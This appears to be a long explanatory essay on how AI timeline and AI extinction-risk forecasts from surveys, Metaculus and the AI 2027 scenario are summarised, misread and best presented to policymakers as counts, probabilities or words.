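With 100 dots, the experts' forecast would correctly get three, but the superforecasters' would still get none. It takes about 1,000 dots to show the superforecasters' 0.38% reasonably well, as four dots, and 10,000 to show it exactly, as 38. Neither array is practical to count in full. If the designer colours and groups the 38 dots, an official can see that they are a small part of the whole, but she will probably have to read the number in a label.

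A 20-dot chart can still be useful for the dates in an AI timeline, where the probabilities are larger. The chance of extinction can go in a sentence beside the chart, as both 0.38% and 38 out of 10,000, so the official doesn't think the missing dot means the forecasters ruled extinction out.

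## How are AI timelines reported now, and what do the summaries leave out?

Most AI timelines reach the public as a single year. In November 2026, an official who looked up four of the best-known sources could have found 2027, 2032, 2042 and 2050. Each year refers to a different event, and three of them depend on a condition that is easy to miss.

The latest year comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts, whose results appear in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The year 2042 comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the group's newest survey. The year 2032 comes from a list of questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts. AGI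 is a loose term for AI that matches people at most mental work. The earliest year comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the AI 2027 scenario, and appears in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Source | Year | Statistic | Event | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute (survey of April–May 2026) | 2050 | Median expert's median year | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | This happens before 2100 |
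| AI Impacts (survey of December 2024) | 2042 | Year when the combined forecast reaches 50% | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | 2032 | Forecasters' median date | Announcement of the first "general AI system" | None stated |
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | 2027 | Year in which the authors think the event is likely | A superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

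### What do the headline years date?

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to one of two questions. Some estimate when high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task, will be feasible, even if nobody has adopted it yet. Others estimate when all occupations will be fully automatable. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* explains that high-level machine intelligence should come no earlier than full automation, because an occupation can be thought of as one complicated task, and machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

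The researchers instead gave much later dates for occupations than for tasks. In the newest edition, the combined forecast reaches 50% in 2042 for every task and in 2098 for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger gap in the previous edition, with dates of 2047 and 2116. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so big, though differences in the definitions and questions may contribute. Headlines usually give only the earlier date. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), a post announcing that year's results, acknowledges that leaving out the answers about occupations biases the headline year.

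AI Impacts gets the year 2042 by fitting a curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reaches 50%. The result is not a typical researcher's answer. If three researchers put the chance by a given year at 10%, 20% and 90%, the average is 40% but the median is 20%. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, confuses the average with the median when it describes the earlier figure of 2047 as a median estimate.

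The survey came out in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024, before any of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. Earlier editions gave 2061 (in 2016), 2059 (in 2022) and 2047 (in 2023), so a new survey might well give an earlier year than 2042. This is especially likely if most forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress, as Todd (2026) argues in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

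On Metaculus, the choice of event changes the forecast date by about four years. Its July 2026 list gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, finds the site's AGI definition too strict because it requires some robotics, which lags behind other AI, and too loose because an AI could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. 80,000 Hours also thinks Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

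The AI Futures Project's headline is that the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, will happen in 2027. The forecast itself is about a superhuman AI researcher, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. All of the authors now think it will likely arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development.

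That assumption matters especially to a policymaker, because her own rule might be part of the slowdown. If she reads 2027 as a plain prediction, she could conclude that it is too late to act, even though the forecast assumes that governments and companies do not act. The AI Impacts condition is less likely to cause this problem, but it also excludes some futures, such as those in which a war disrupts science.

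### What do 80% and 2050 mean together?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and when this will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it will happen. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The heading above these results reads "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" and omits the condition that it happens at all.

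If we read these numbers as one person's view, we can easily turn them into counts. In 80 of 100 futures, the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. It agrees by 2039 in 20 of those futures, by 2050 in 40 and by 2065 in 60.

| Period | Futures in which the panel agrees that AGI exists | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 20 | 20 |
| 2040 to 2050 | 20 | 40 |
| 2051 to 2065 | 20 | 60 |
| 2066 to 2099 | 20 | 80 |
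| Not before 2100 | 20 | – |

The official can now see that the event happens by 2050 in only 40 of the 100 futures, which is less than an even chance. If the 20 futures between 2051 and 2065 are evenly spread, the unconditional median is about 2058. The range from 2039 to 2065 contains only 40 futures, although it looks like the middle half of the forecast. In a quantile dotplot with 20 dots, each row of this table would get four dots.

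However, the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate lists of answers, and no single expert need hold both views. Three invented experts show how much this can matter:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 15% |

The medians of the first two columns match the institute's results, and multiplying them gives 40%. But the median expert in this group puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at 15%. Finding that figure requires multiplying each expert's two answers, as in the last column, before taking the median.

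Given these medians, the panel's median chance of AGI by 2050 could be well below 40% but not much above 50%. At least half of the panel gave 2050 or later as the year by which AGI has an even chance, if it comes this century. Even if all of these experts were certain that it would come this century, they would give it no more than about a 50% chance by 2050. The institute could remove this uncertainty by calculating each expert's overall chance of AGI by 2030, 2040, 2050 and so on, and publishing the medians.

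Reports also need to describe the forecast event carefully. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But a footnote to the same article describes an AI that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, and does not mention cost. A reader who relies on the footnote will have a different system in mind. The forecast is also about when panelists will agree that a system qualifies, and they could take years to recognise that it does.

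A similar problem led to an error in one of the institute's earlier reports. LEAP panelists had to predict what percentage of the panel in 2030 would describe AI progress as "rapid", but the report presented their answers as the probability of rapid progress. The two can differ greatly. Someone who is certain that only 30% of panelists will choose "rapid" may be nearly certain that progress will not be rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that respondents probably misunderstood the question because it was long and complicated. They did not obviously rush, since experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute has since corrected the wording.

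According to another of its headings, experts "predict" that AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, but the median expert gave this a 50% chance. An official could easily mistake the 80% for the probability of the forecast coming true, when it is how often the AI has to succeed.

### Does it matter whether experts give a year or a probability?

Researchers can ask respondents for the probability that an event will happen by a given year, such as 2034 (a fixed-year question), or for the year by which it has a given probability of happening, such as 50% (a fixed-probability question). Both kinds of answer are points on the same cumulative curve, so they ought to be consistent.

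AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two types of question for the whole survey, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reported a substantial difference between the two types in the first edition, in 2016. Researchers asked for the year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a median answer of 40 years away, while those asked for its probability within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Expressed as counts, high-level machine intelligence arrives within 40 years in 50 of 100 futures according to the first group and in 30 according to the second. AI Impacts still uses both types, but its headline year combines the answers, so readers can't see the difference.

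Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, compared the two types on another subject. In May 2024, they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. The table shows the median answers.

| Question | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
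| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

The near-term answers are fairly consistent. If the chance is 10% in 2030 and 50% in 2050, a straight line between them gives 18% in 2034, not far from the 25% that researchers gave directly. The answers about 2100 differ much more. Answers from researchers who gave a probability imply that no AI has subjective experience by 2100 in 30 of 100 futures, compared with only 10 of 100 for researchers who gave years. Among members of the public, the figure for 2100 was 40 of 100 for those who gave a probability, but for those who gave years it was already down to 10 by 2075.

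One likely reason is that people answering the fixed-probability question could not choose "never". Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the dates people gave earlier and less reliable. When asked separately, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience. Someone with that belief cannot name a year by which the chance reaches 90% without contradicting herself.

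Dreksler and colleagues also fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the medians from the two types of question (p = 0.88). The type of question therefore seems to have had little effect on the medians, but comparing medians would not detect a difference in the probability people gave to the event never happening. In the AI Impacts result, the median shifted too, so there is no standard correction for converting one type of answer into the other.

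The choice of average made a bigger difference than the type of question. AI researchers' median year for a 50% chance of AI having subjective experience was 2050, but their mean was 2101 because some gave very distant years. The public's mean was 2179. A journalist could accurately report any of these as the "average" answer.

### How did 2027 become a prediction?

The AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, tells a detailed story in which AI development speeds up dramatically in 2027. People have since treated the year in its title as a most likely year, a median and a firm prediction, which are different things. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, traces how this happened. A few years earlier, the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2027 for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and the scenario took its name from that date. By the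 time it was being written, his median was later, and the scenario instead illustrated how things might go if AI arrived early. Many media outlets nevertheless reported 2027 as a precise prediction.

Ord also describes Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026 for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but there was only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. The most likely year came before the median because the forecast had a high peak in the next few years and a long tail of later dates.

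A headline could thus have given Kokotajlo's forecast as 2027 (the year of his scenario), 2028 (his most likely year) or 2030 (his median). *AGI Forecasting*, from the personal newsletter JLW Newsletter, has a chart whose caption refers to "AI 2027's median AGI forecast" slipping by three years. The caption may accurately describe Kokotajlo's own median, which was once 2027, but a scenario describes one course of events and has no median. A reader would probably think that the authors had predicted 2027 and then changed their minds.

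The project's updates in 2026 are also hard to compare, because they emphasise different milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, shortened the timelines slightly and added new methods, including one that estimates how much AI speeds up programmers. The November update is about the superhuman AI researcher.

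The dates 2030, mid 2028 and 2027 each refer to a different event, so putting them on a single chart would wrongly suggest that one forecast fell by three years within a year. For the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance before 2029 in August, and in November he and his co-authors all considered 2027 likely, which is still a large change in three months. The change followed an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

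Mother Jones also quotes Kokotajlo's remark that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". The remark gives no probability and omits the assumption that nobody slows AI down. The words "after all", which also appear in the update's title, misleadingly suggest that 2027 had been the prediction all along. The article does note that many of the community's premises remain hotly contested and that most of its members expect extreme risks to be a few years away.

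### Should a forecaster give one date or a broad range?

Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree about when AI will transform the world, and someone with a narrow forecast has to assume that almost everyone who disagrees with her is wrong. Many of the experts also have broad forecasts, which overlap even when their medians are far apart. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

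Ord thinks a single number communicates this uncertainty badly. Most people would take "4 years" to mean something like "between 3 and 5 years", when a forecaster such as Kokotajlo meant that there was a 10% chance within one year and a 10% chance beyond 25. If the named year then passes without incident, people may dismiss the forecaster and everyone associated with her. Ord also suspects that some of the disagreement about timelines is illusory. Someone who stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years and someone who stresses that it will probably take longer could both be describing the same forecast.

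Ord divides Kokotajlo's earlier forecast by US presidential term to show planners what a single number leaves out. Expressed as counts, the forecast has transformative AI arriving during the current term in 28 of 100 futures, the next term in 35, the one after that in 13, and later in 24. The next term is the most likely, but a government that planned only for that term would be wrong in 65 of the 100 futures. It would be unprepared if transformative AI came early, and would neglect slow work that could help if it came late, such as training new experts or building a research field.

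Broad forecasts have disadvantages too. Ord recognises that a minister who hears that many dates are credible may choose the one that suits her. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Another minister may decide to wait until the experts agree, which will probably happen only when it is too late to do much. A specific date gives officials something to prepare for, and a scenario like AI 2027, unlike a probability curve, shows them the order in which things might happen.

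A concrete forecast is also easier to check than one spread over a century. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the AI 2027 scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the scenario projected, and that at OpenAI the length of task AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied. His evidence points in the opposite direction from METR's estimate for Anthropic.

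The argument from disagreement is also weaker than it appears, because experts who give different dates are often forecasting different events. The same person can consistently expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and the automation of every occupation in 2098. Strong evidence should also narrow a broad forecast. If METR's estimate is as informative as the AI Futures Project believes, a forecast concentrated on the next few years is reasonable.

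But the project's forecast changed greatly in three months, and others, such as Naam, read the evidence differently, so an official has good reason not to plan around 2027 alone. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he takes the possibility very seriously. He thinks a good plan has to work if AI advances that quickly and include a fallback in case it doesn't.

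The count by presidential term is therefore more useful than any of the summary years to the official whose rule takes four years to finish. It shows that AI would arrive before January 2029, with the rule still unfinished, in 28 of the 100 futures, and that she would have completed at least the first two years of drafting in the other 72. She might have expected the rule to be ready just in time if she had heard only the median of 2030, or thought it pointless to start if she had heard only the scenario's date of 2027. The November forecast would move many of the 72 later futures into 2027, which strengthens the case for a faster interim measure, but she would still need a rule that works if AI comes later.

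## What does "20 out of 100" mean for an event that can happen only once?

A count such as "28 of 100 futures" is easy to plan with, but those futures are hypothetical. In medicine, the 100 are usually patients, and a doctor who reads that 20 of them had a side effect can ask who they were and how long they took the drug. Those patients are the probability's reference class, the group of cases it refers to. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so a forecast of its arrival is a single-event probability, which has no obvious reference class.

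"20 out of 100" can therefore mean very different things:

| Statement | What the 100 are | What someone could count |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 patients had a side effect | People who took a drug | The patients |
| It rains in 20 of 100 simulations | Runs of a weather model | The runs, and later the rainy days |
| AGI arrives by 2030 in 20 of 100 simulations | Runs of a model of AI progress | The runs |
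| AGI arrives by 2030 in 20 of 100 futures | Imagined cases that express a judgement | Nothing |
| 20 of 100 experts expect AGI by 2030 | People who answered a survey | The experts, but this is not a probability of AGI |

The third statement sounds like the second, but the modellers may have chosen the model's most important assumptions by judgement. Running the model 10,000 times would make the count more precise without improving those assumptions.

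### What do people think a 30% chance of rain means?

A psychiatrist used to tell patients that Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have a problem, but he later found that many of them expected one in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) uses this story to show how easily people supply the wrong reference class without anyone noticing.

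In one survey, 750 people in five cities were asked what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. The correct answer was that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two thirds of respondents in New York chose this, but only a fifth to a third did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. The most common answer in those four cities was that it will rain for 30% of the time, and others thought that it will rain in 30% of the region. Both wrong answers imply that it will definitely rain at some time or in some place.

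An official could make the same mistake with a forecast that AI has a 20% chance of automating most office jobs by 2035. If she takes this to mean that AI will automate 20% of office jobs, she will prepare for a modest change that is certain instead of a huge one that is unlikely.

The misreadings had little effect on what people said they would do about rain. On average, those who understood the forecast said they would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, compared with 54% for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to area. But carrying an umbrella takes little effort, and the official's mistake could have much greater consequences.

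People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the right answer (the correlation was 0.2). When respondents explained the forecast in their own words, several thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Athens came close to the idea of imagined futures: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow."

Some of the confusion may come from how researchers word the answers. In *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018), researchers suspected that people reject the correct answer, "30% of the days like tomorrow", because it is hard to picture. They wrote a new correct answer saying that at least a minimum amount of rain falls in 30% of tomorrow's forecast ensemble, a set of simulations with slightly different starting conditions. People chose this answer more often than the old one.

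However, the new wording caused a different problem. In a pilot study with 121 people, 60% understood that the percentage came from simulations, but 29% thought it came from forecasters. This mistake would be even easier to make with AI, because many published AI forecasts do come from surveys of experts. A briefing that says "20 of 100 simulated futures" should probably add that the number is not a share of experts.

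These studies help explain why counts may not work as well for weather as for medical tests. Joslyn and Nichols found that people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency. One possible reason is that "9 in 10" makes people wonder what the ten are, whereas they already know percentages from weather reports. If so, an unexplained count could also be harder to understand than a percentage in an AI forecast.

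People can still use a number without knowing its exact reference class. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, reports that estimates such as "a 30% chance" help people tell when they need to take precautions. They also increase trust in the forecast, and people without higher education benefit too. The Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* also rejects the assumption that the public can't understand probabilities. One of its suggested displays has ten weather symbols, three of which show rain. This is a frequency format, but weather reports often use a row of symbols for successive hours, so some readers may think it will rain for three hours out of ten.

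Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend stating what the percentage refers to. For a 30% chance of rain, they suggest explaining that in 3 out of 10 times when meteorologists make this prediction, there is at least a trace of rain the next day. The reference class is then the meteorologists' predictions, and a weather service can check thousands of them.

Murphy and Winkler (1971) defined a probability forecast in a way that needs no reference class. In their definition, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain would be equally happy to receive $3 for certain or $10 if it rains. The number describes how strongly she believes that it will rain on this one occasion. An AI forecaster can always give a probability in this sense, but the claim "when I make this prediction, I am right 3 times in 10" is justified only if there is a record of similar predictions.

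### Do election forecasts cause the same confusion?

A presidential election also happens only once, although there have been earlier ones to learn from. Forecasters can report the share of the vote they expect a candidate to win or her chance of winning, and a small lead in votes can mean a large chance of victory. Suppose a candidate is expected to get 52% of the vote, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points. The standard deviation is then 4 / 1.96, or about 2.04 points. If Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its mean, her chance of winning is:

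P(win) = 1 − Φ((50 − 52) / 2.04) ≈ 84%

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, compared two ways of presenting an election forecast in an experiment with 4,151 people from a Pew Research Center panel. People who saw the leading candidate's chance of winning were more certain that the candidate would win than those who saw the equivalent vote share and margin of error. About 1 in 10 people confused a chance of winning with a share of the vote, but people did not mistake a vote share for a chance of winning.

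Reading an 84% chance of winning as a vote share is clearly wrong. Being more certain that the leader will win may not be, because people who see a forecast vote share of 52% could underestimate the leader's chances. But greater certainty can still change behaviour. In a second study, participants in a game that simulated elections voted less often as the chance of winning moved away from 50%. Forecasts of vote shares had no detectable effect.

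Westwood and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people would understand the forecast better if it were worded as "if the election were repeated 1,000 times, candidate A would win 850 times". Their experiment did not test this wording. The wording solves the confusion between a candidate's chance of winning and their vote share, but it describes repeated elections that will never take place, and readers can't tell from the count whether the model behind it is any good.

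In 2016, many forecasters gave Hillary Clinton more than a 90% chance of winning. Westwood and colleagues attribute this to forecasters not fully accounting for polling errors, which are often about twice as large as the published margins suggest. In the example above, doubling the margin of error to 8 points lowers the candidate's chance from 84% to 69%, or from about 840 wins in 1,000 imagined elections to about 690. The two counts look equally exact, although the first comes from a model that is far too confident.

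A faulty number can also spread quickly. On election night in 2018, the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight briefly put the Republicans' chance of winning the House of Representatives at 60% because its live model handled partial results badly. Meanwhile, the odds of a Republican win on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50%. The timing suggests that traders were following the forecast, although some may have misread the early results themselves.

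Charts could make such forecasts easier to read, but people's reactions to election charts also depend on their party and their trust in the forecaster, which makes the effect of the chart hard to isolate. AI risk is less partisan in most countries than a presidential election, but an official who distrusts AI companies or safety campaigners may similarly react to the source of a forecast.

### Can anyone justify a probability of extinction?

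If nobody can count the cases, an official may reasonably ask where the number came from. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that there is no good answer for human extinction caused by AI. They largely accept that unique events can have probabilities, but they think a government needs to justify a policy to the people it burdens. If it restricts the release of open AI models, for example, it can't just tell the affected companies and users that a forecaster said 10%.

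Past cases could justify a figure like 20 out of 100. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing different past data might change the estimate by about 20%. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

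A reliable theory could make up for the lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones, and physics helps them estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI will need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain, but this assumption is much less reliable than those about asteroids. It also doesn't help estimate whether people would lose control of AGI.

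The probability then has to come from the forecasters' judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero, a difference of at least a factor of 100 even after months of debate. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' reasons were mostly speculation, such as an AI cooling the planet to help its computers run faster.

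A good forecasting record may not be enough reason to trust an unexplained estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to that question, and that ordinary scoring hardly detects exaggerated small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, which averages squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

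These numbers are so large because very few of the questions concern rare events. A test that contained only rare events would be much more revealing. If someone correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, about three should happen, and the chance that none happens is about 5% (0.99 to the power of 300). Researchers could therefore catch a forecaster who routinely says 1% when the truth is one in a million. They still couldn't be sure that someone who passed this test would be right about AI.

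Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will be immensely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Scoring may also raise the estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen is barely penalized. Someone who thinks the probability is between 0.01% and 1% therefore has a reason to answer closer to 1%.

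They also acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive. They think those who want to restrict people's freedom bear the burden of proof. On this view, a government should choose policies that help across a wide range of possible risk levels, including a negligible one, and should not restrict AI development.

The missing reference class and the huge disagreement are good reasons not to base a policy on a single number, but they do not show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a probability claim about an unprecedented event. A commenter on the essay made a similar point, asking whether policies should also be beneficial on balance if the risk is high.

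Another commenter noted that an official needs to know how much her rule would change the risk. Counts make it easier to see that this requires two sets of 100 futures, one with the rule and one without. Scientists can calculate what happens if nobody tries to deflect an asteroid, but "nobody does anything" has no clear meaning for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

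### Would words be more honest than numbers?

The official has to make a decision even if no one can justify an exact probability. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if a certain AI accident happened. On average, the rule pays for itself if the chance of the accident is above 2%. If she rejects the rule because it costs too much, she is acting as if the chance is below 2%, even if she never states a number. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a private belief is not enough to justify imposing costs on others. But rejecting the rule exposes people to the damage from an accident, and she would have to justify that too.

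She could avoid numbers by calling the risk "remote" or "serious", but she would still be judging how likely the event is, and these words would hide that judgement. Friedman, Baker and colleagues give the example of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good.

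Friedman and colleagues measured how much information forecasts can lose when they are expressed in words instead of numbers. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people who answered 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into a few categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and calculated how much this worsened its Brier score.

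With two categories, for example, a forecast of 95% is rounded to 75%. If the event happens, the squared error rises from 0.05² (0.0025) to 0.25² (0.0625). The table shows how much rounding increased the Brier scores overall.

| Categories | All forecasters, average | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, average | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |
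| Three | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Seven equal | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Seven unequal, from 2015 US intelligence guidelines | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |

The increases for superforecasters look so large partly because their original errors were small, but replacing their forecasts with "low", "medium" or "high" would still lose much of what makes them useful. The argument against seven well-chosen categories is much weaker, because they worsened scores across all forecasters by less than 1%. The calculation assumes that everyone reads a word as the midpoint of its category. Kennedy did not read it that way, so words could lose more information in practice than the table suggests.

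When Friedman and colleagues looked only at forecasts below 15% or above 85%, rounding to seven equal categories improved the median Brier score by 0.5% for all forecasters but worsened it by 32% for superforecasters. Extra precision in a small probability may therefore be worth keeping only when the forecaster is very good. In the tournament on extinction, both the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would fall in the lowest of the seven categories, so a single word for that category would hide an eightfold disagreement.

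A more basic obstacle to applying these results to AI catastrophe is that people made the forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues warn that they can't tell from the data whether precision helps with forecasts several years ahead. The results are most relevant to AI questions that will have an answer within months, such as whether a company will release a certain model by the end of the year. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a role for forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build up a record.

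Even on short-range questions, the average superforecaster in the study could reliably distinguish only about 11 categories of probability, each roughly 9 percentage points wide. This is a cautious estimate, but it suggests that a forecaster who changes "20 of 100 futures" to "21 of 100" is probably not telling the official anything new.

### Does a count make a guess look measured?

Percentages already make a guess seem more authoritative. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people trust quantified risks more because most probabilities come from some grounded method. Counts could strengthen this impression, since a researcher would also use "20 of 100" to report cases she had observed. But the word "futures" may remind readers that the cases are imaginary, as the woman in Athens seemed to understand when she spoke of 100 lives.

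None of these studies tests which effect is stronger. Respondents to the rain surveys said what they thought a percentage refers to, and the election experiment compared two different quantities. Friedman and colleagues changed the forecasts after people had made them and did not show the results to any readers. The clinicians in the earlier studies of violence judged the danger greater when the risk was written as "20 out of 100" than as "20%", but a risk can seem larger without seeming better supported by evidence.

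A direct test would give officials the same expert judgement as either "20%" or "20 of 100 futures", and tell half of each group that nobody had observed or simulated any cases. Researchers could then ask the officials what evidence they thought the number was based on, and how much they would change their own estimate if another expert said 5%. If counts make a judgement seem to come from measurement, officials who saw "20 of 100 futures" should describe more evidence and change their estimates less. If that is because they mistook the futures for data, the difference should be smaller among officials who were told there were no cases.

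Neither format shows how much evidence supports a forecast, which is one reason some researchers prefer other measures, such as Belief and Plausibility. A briefing can still help an official picture the probability as a count, without implying that anyone has observed 100 cases: "The panel's median estimate is 20%, the same as the chance of drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 20 of them red. This is the panel's judgement, and nobody has counted or simulated any futures."

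## How should disagreement and thin evidence among forecasters be shown?

A single count can summarise a panel without matching any member's view. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptical of the danger, and asked each to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median forecast at the start was 25% in the concerned group and 0.10% in the sceptical group. After eight weeks of reading and debate, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

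The starting figures appear in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Lohn sometimes describes the outcome as extinction, but the study's definition also included a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The forecasts are too old to represent current opinion, but the gap between them is a good test of how to show disagreement.

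### What does a pooled forecast hide?

The simplest way to combine 0.1% and 25% is to average them, which gives about 12.6%. Another common method is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

Odds = √((0.001 / 0.999) × (0.25 / 0.75)) ≈ 0.0183

Probability = 0.0183 / 1.0183 ≈ 1.8%

The average forecast is 13 futures in 100, and the geometric mean is 2 in 100. An official who thinks her rule is worth adopting if the risk exceeds 5% would adopt it after reading the first number and reject it after reading the second. She couldn't tell from either number that the forecasters fall into two camps, or that almost all of them may disagree with that number.

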